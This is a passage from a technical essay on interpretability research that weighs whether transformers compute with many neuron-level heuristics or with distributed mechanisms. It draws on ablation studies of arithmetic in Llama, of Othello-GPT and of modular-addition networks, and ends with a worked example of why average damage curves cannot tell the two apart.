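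When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers tried to repair the failure by copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, whereas copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, the successful run had already reached the answer, so the repairs show only that these neurons carry the answer, not how the model worked it out.

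The rules were less stable than the set of neurons. Naganna and colleagues applied the 60% matching procedure in each form and sorted the results into families, such as rules about the range of the answer or the digits of an input. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three forms, although the families usually overlapped. For additions written as equations, about four fifths of the labels in Llama-3-8B concerned the answer rather than the numbers being added. A label such as "the answer is between 240 and 270" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the network estimated the answer.

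### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, trained on lists of random legal moves. It never receives the board or the rules, yet more than 99% of its predicted moves are legal.

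Researchers showed in 2023 that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, can identify each square of the board as empty, "mine" or "yours" with over 99% accuracy from the network's fourth layer on. When they changed the activity so that the probe gave a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it. This is good evidence that the network has a world model.

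In 2024 another group proposed that Othello-GPT works out both the board and the legal moves with many separate rules. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and looked for neurons that were active only when one of a small group of these patterns was present. In layers 4 to 6, 75.2% of the patterns had at least one neuron that detected them almost perfectly, and 90.6% had one that met a looser standard. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of moves to other squares by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing such a neuron made the move about 15% more likely, because neurons there reduce the probability of legal moves. Averaging over all the layers would hide these opposite effects.

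An effect of 1.5% is very selective but very small. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of neurons with the same function. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When such neurons were replaced with the output of their trees, the predicted moves stayed mostly legal, but replacing them with zeros or averages sharply reduced the number of legal moves.

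Singh and colleagues then chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, such as one on a diagonal and one along a row. They silenced the neurons whose trees respond to the first pattern and compared positions in which only that pattern was present with positions in which only the other was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the effect was clearest:

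| Measure | Pattern whose neurons they silenced | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% |
| Legal-move accuracy after silencing | 99.8% | 99.9% |

On the strictest measure, the effect was ten times as common for the pattern the neurons should detect. Over all 60 playable squares, it was about four times as common (5.8% against 1.5%). But in most positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

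Legal-move accuracy barely changes after the damage, because a prediction counts as wrong only if an illegal square ranks above a legal one, and the network normally gives illegal squares almost no probability. In one example, the score of a legal move fell from 8.6 to 2.6, but the prediction still counted as correct because the illegal squares scored about 2.3. Probability depends exponentially on the score, so the move lost more than 99% of its probability if the other scores stayed about the same. A damage curve based on this accuracy would be almost flat even though specific moves had lost nearly all their probability.

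Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of its board. They removed the two directions of activity that a probe uses to read each square at the end of layer 5, then trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing among three options. Many neurons contribute to the board representation, but at that layer the network has only one version of it that a linear probe can read.

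Othello-GPT therefore contains both rules and a world model. The early layers compute a representation of the board, and many neurons in layers 5 and 6 respond to patterns in it that make a move legal. Evidence that individual neurons follow short rules isn't evidence against the board representation, because the rules used to select moves take that representation as input.

### An algorithm run in parallel

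A parallel version of an exact algorithm can also look like a collection of local rules. A circuit can add two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps by using many simple gates at once. Each gate combines a few signals, and no single gate does the addition. Similarly, a program that finds legal moves in Othello might loop over every square and direction. A machine that makes all those checks at once has about a thousand separate pattern detectors instead of a loop.

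The 1,036 patterns illustrate this. Applying the definition of a legal move to every square in all eight directions generates 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. A network that had learned exactly this definition would still need some way to detect each pattern in each place, because a transformer's neurons have no built-in way to reuse one check at different places on the board.

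Rules that are sometimes wrong are better evidence of heuristics. One neuron in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the internal board towards giving B4, C4 and D4 to that player. Because it doesn't check the colours of the discs, it sometimes fires by mistake, and later layers have to correct the board. Shortcuts of some kind are probably unavoidable, because a game can last 60 moves and a network with eight layers cannot replay them one at a time.

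A 2025 experiment on the same network counts against the idea that neurons with simple rules do all of its computation. The experimenter looked for neurons that respond when a move should flip a certain number of discs in a certain direction. For each move, the experimenter kept only the neurons whose rule applied and set all the others to their average values. The network then tracked the flipped discs no better than when every neuron was set to its average, except in later layers, where many neurons had been kept. This is only mild evidence, because the experiment covered one family of rules and used a loose standard for matching neurons to them. It is consistent with Singh and colleagues' analysis, in which more than half of the neurons in layer 5 had no short description. Much of the network's representation of the board also seems to come from attention heads that copy the colours of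 discs from earlier moves, with the most weight on recent ones.

### One algorithm spread over many neurons

Modular addition provides a contrast, because researchers know in detail what the trained networks compute. In this task, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons on this task and worked out its method. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at five frequencies, which determine how far round the circle each step of one takes it. Every possible answer c to a + b then gets the score

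score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one for which every cosine equals 1.

According to the formula, if all five frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and its closest rival 2.6, a lead of 2.4. Removing one frequency reduces the lead to between 0.8 and 1.5, depending on which one. With a single frequency left, the lead is only 0.0015, but the right answer still comes first. Without noise, accuracy would therefore stay at 100% while the lead shrank, then drop to chance when the last frequency was removed. In a real network, noise would cause errors earlier.

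Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the trained network's final scores. Removing any of the five clearly increased the loss, a measure of error that is low when the right answer has high probability. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the five frequencies from the neurons to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

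Each frequency depends on many neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each responded mainly to one frequency, 44 of them to frequency 14. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, explains how such neurons combine, using a network whose weights he could write down. Each neuron produces a wave that peaks at the right answer, along with several unwanted waves. The useful waves line up, while the unwanted ones have random offsets and mostly cancel. The unwanted total grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, as crosstalk does in the matrix memory. Extra neurons in this network repeat the same frequencies with different offsets, which adds no new features but raises accuracy by improving the cancellation.

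Gromov varied the number of neurons rather than deleting any, but each neuron's weights in his formula are independent of the others, so deleting random neurons leaves roughly a narrower version of the same network. His curve of accuracy against width therefore also shows how accuracy falls as one algorithm loses neurons, and the decline is gradual. Two later papers make it plausible that other networks degrade in a similar way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a related construction with a more common type of neuron gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that trained neurons contribute with similar strength, so none dominates. Trained networks might still be more fragile than Gromov's formula suggests, because training tunes the offsets to cancel better than random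 ones would, and deleting neurons would disturb that cancellation.

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, deleted neurons directly. Their networks added numbers modulo 31 with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, where they made the deletions. Ordinary training left about 84 of these neurons nearly unused. By adjusting the size of the learning signal so that every neuron received an equally large one, they spread the same method over almost the whole layer. To measure the spread, they calculated an effective number of neurons,

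(Σa)²/Σa²

where a is the strength of a neuron's outgoing connections. This equals the number of neurons if all have the same strength, and 1 if a single neuron has all of it. It rose from about 154 to 254. Accuracy on new sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

The spread-out networks withstood the deletion of random neurons better, while the concentrated ones tolerated more pruning, which makes sense because they had many neurons they could do without. Which design holds up better therefore depends on how one chooses the neurons to remove. Sager and colleagues found the same algorithm in both, so a difference in damage curves is not evidence of a different algorithm.

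The individual neurons can even look like heuristics. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) shows that each neuron in the first layer is active only for certain groups of answers. If the numbers wrap around at 66, for instance, one neuron might respond when the answer's remainder after division by 6 is 5, 0 or 1. A procedure that matches neurons to rules could easily classify this neuron as a remainder rule. The paper argues that earlier researchers mistook such differences between neurons for different algorithms, when the networks all used one general method.

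Experimenters can distinguish a frequency from a rule about particular answers by comparing the losses across sums. The score above depends only on a + b − c, so removing a whole frequency reduces the right answer's lead over the answer three places away by the same amount for every sum. Removing all the neurons for "the answer is between 150 and 180" should mainly affect sums with answers in that range. If an experimenter removes only some of a frequency's neurons, the loss may vary between sums, because the unwanted waves no longer cancel equally well for all of them.

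### The older results applied to transformers

In these studies of arithmetic, Othello and modular addition, researchers never infer heuristics from a smooth damage curve alone. Veit and colleagues come closest when they infer an ensemble from a smooth curve, but its members are paths through the network, not rules about inputs. The older work on damage still matters as a warning about what a smooth curve could show and as a check on the selective losses that researchers do rely on.

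Hunter's explanation of Lashley's rats shows that separate localised cues can produce a smooth average curve, so a smooth curve from a transformer is compatible with a bag of heuristics. It would not be evidence against a world model, just as the rats' curve was not evidence against localised cues. Lashley used blind rats to test whether the visual cortex had any function besides vision. The equivalent test in a transformer is to silence a rule's neurons on inputs where the rule doesn't apply. Singh and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to this. On average, silencing the neurons lowered the move's probability half as much where their pattern was absent as where it was present. These neurons must therefore do more than detect that pattern, although the extra work could also consist of rules, since one decision tree can contain several.

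In the mathematical models, a matrix memory and a vote of 240 rules had the same curve under random damage, and Gromov's network for modular addition adds up many weak contributions in the same way. A smooth curve from a transformer is therefore no reason to prefer heuristics to a single distributed mechanism. It can count against designs expected to collapse early, but only for the kind and range of damage tested.

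Selective losses need cautious interpretation, because Wood's simulations produced them in a memory with no separate stores. Similarly, silencing some neurons in Llama might impair sums with an even first number without those neurons being a separate rule for even numbers. Shallice's objection that such effects depend on tiny networks is weaker here, because inputs such as "226 − 68" and "226 − 69" are very similar. But Wood's result does not explain why a rule chosen beforehand should predict the failures across thousands of prompts. Such predictions make Nikankin and colleagues' evidence stronger than a selective loss noticed afterwards.

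If researchers went further and found a double dissociation, silencing one set of neurons would impair sums with small answers and silencing another would impair sums with large ones. The two sets would have to differ in what they contribute, but both could belong to one mechanism for all sums. Plaut's network produced a similar crossover between concrete and abstract words, even though both kinds of word used both of the damaged paths. Chance would be a less likely explanation than in the small networks of the 1990s, since Bullinaria and Chater found that chance dissociations disappear as networks grow. Chance dissociations could reappear if researchers searched thousands of sets of neurons and reported the most selective ones.

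If silencing a rule's neurons barely changes the model's answers to the prompts the rule covers, the rule may be unimportant, or later layers may have compensated for the loss (self-repair). The average fall of 29 points in Llama might therefore understate how much the intact model uses each rule.

### Two networks with the same average curve

In an example with invented numbers, two networks each have five sets of 1,000 neurons and answer the same 100 problems. When the networks are intact, the right answer to every problem scores 5. The strongest wrong answer scores 0.5 on problems 1–20, 1.5 on 21–40, 2.5 on 41–60, 3.5 on 61–80 and 4.5 on 81–100. Both networks therefore get every problem right, and the right answer's lead on each problem is the same in both.

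In the rule network, each set of neurons handles 20 problems and adds all 5 points to the right answer for each one. Set 1 handles problems 1–20, set 2 handles 21–40, and so on. In the shared network, every set adds 1 point to the right answer for every problem.

| Sets removed | Wrong in the rule network | Wrong in the shared network | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | 81–100 | 80% |
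| 2 | 21–40 | 81–100 | 80% |
| 1 and 2 | 1–40 | 61–100 | 60% |
| 4 and 5 | 61–100 | 61–100 | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 1–80 | 21–100 | 20% |

The two networks have identical average curves whichever sets the experimenter removes, but they can fail on different problems. The rule network's failures depend on which sets are removed, while the shared network always fails first on the problems with the smallest leads. One experiment may not reveal this difference, because removing sets 4 and 5 causes the same errors in both networks.

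The average of a graded score has the same limitation. Removing set 1 lowers the right answer's score by an average of 1 point in both networks. In the rule network, 20 problems lose 5 points each and the others lose nothing, while in the shared network every problem loses 1 point.

Random damage would hide the difference. If an experimenter silences 20% of all the neurons at random, each set loses about 200 of its 1,000. The right answer to every problem then scores about 4 in both networks, and both fail on problems 81–100, so even a complete record of the failures would not distinguish them. To do that, the experimenter has to guess how the neurons group together, remove one group at a time, and compare the losses with those expected from that grouping.

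Silencing one rule's neurons in Llama3-8B caused a partial loss of performance that was larger on the prompts the rule covers. If each problem depended on a single rule, the silencing should have ruined those prompts and left the rest alone. If all the neurons contributed equally to every problem, the choice of rule should have made no difference. The result matches neither prediction exactly, and could come from many overlapping rules or from a shared code in which neurons have uneven effects.

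One could test both patterns in a single network, Othello-GPT. Silencing the neurons for one diagonal pattern should mainly affect the move that the pattern allows. Removing the part of the internal board that represents a single square should affect every move whose legality depends on that square. If both predictions held, the results would separate the contributions of the rules and the board more clearly than any average curve could.
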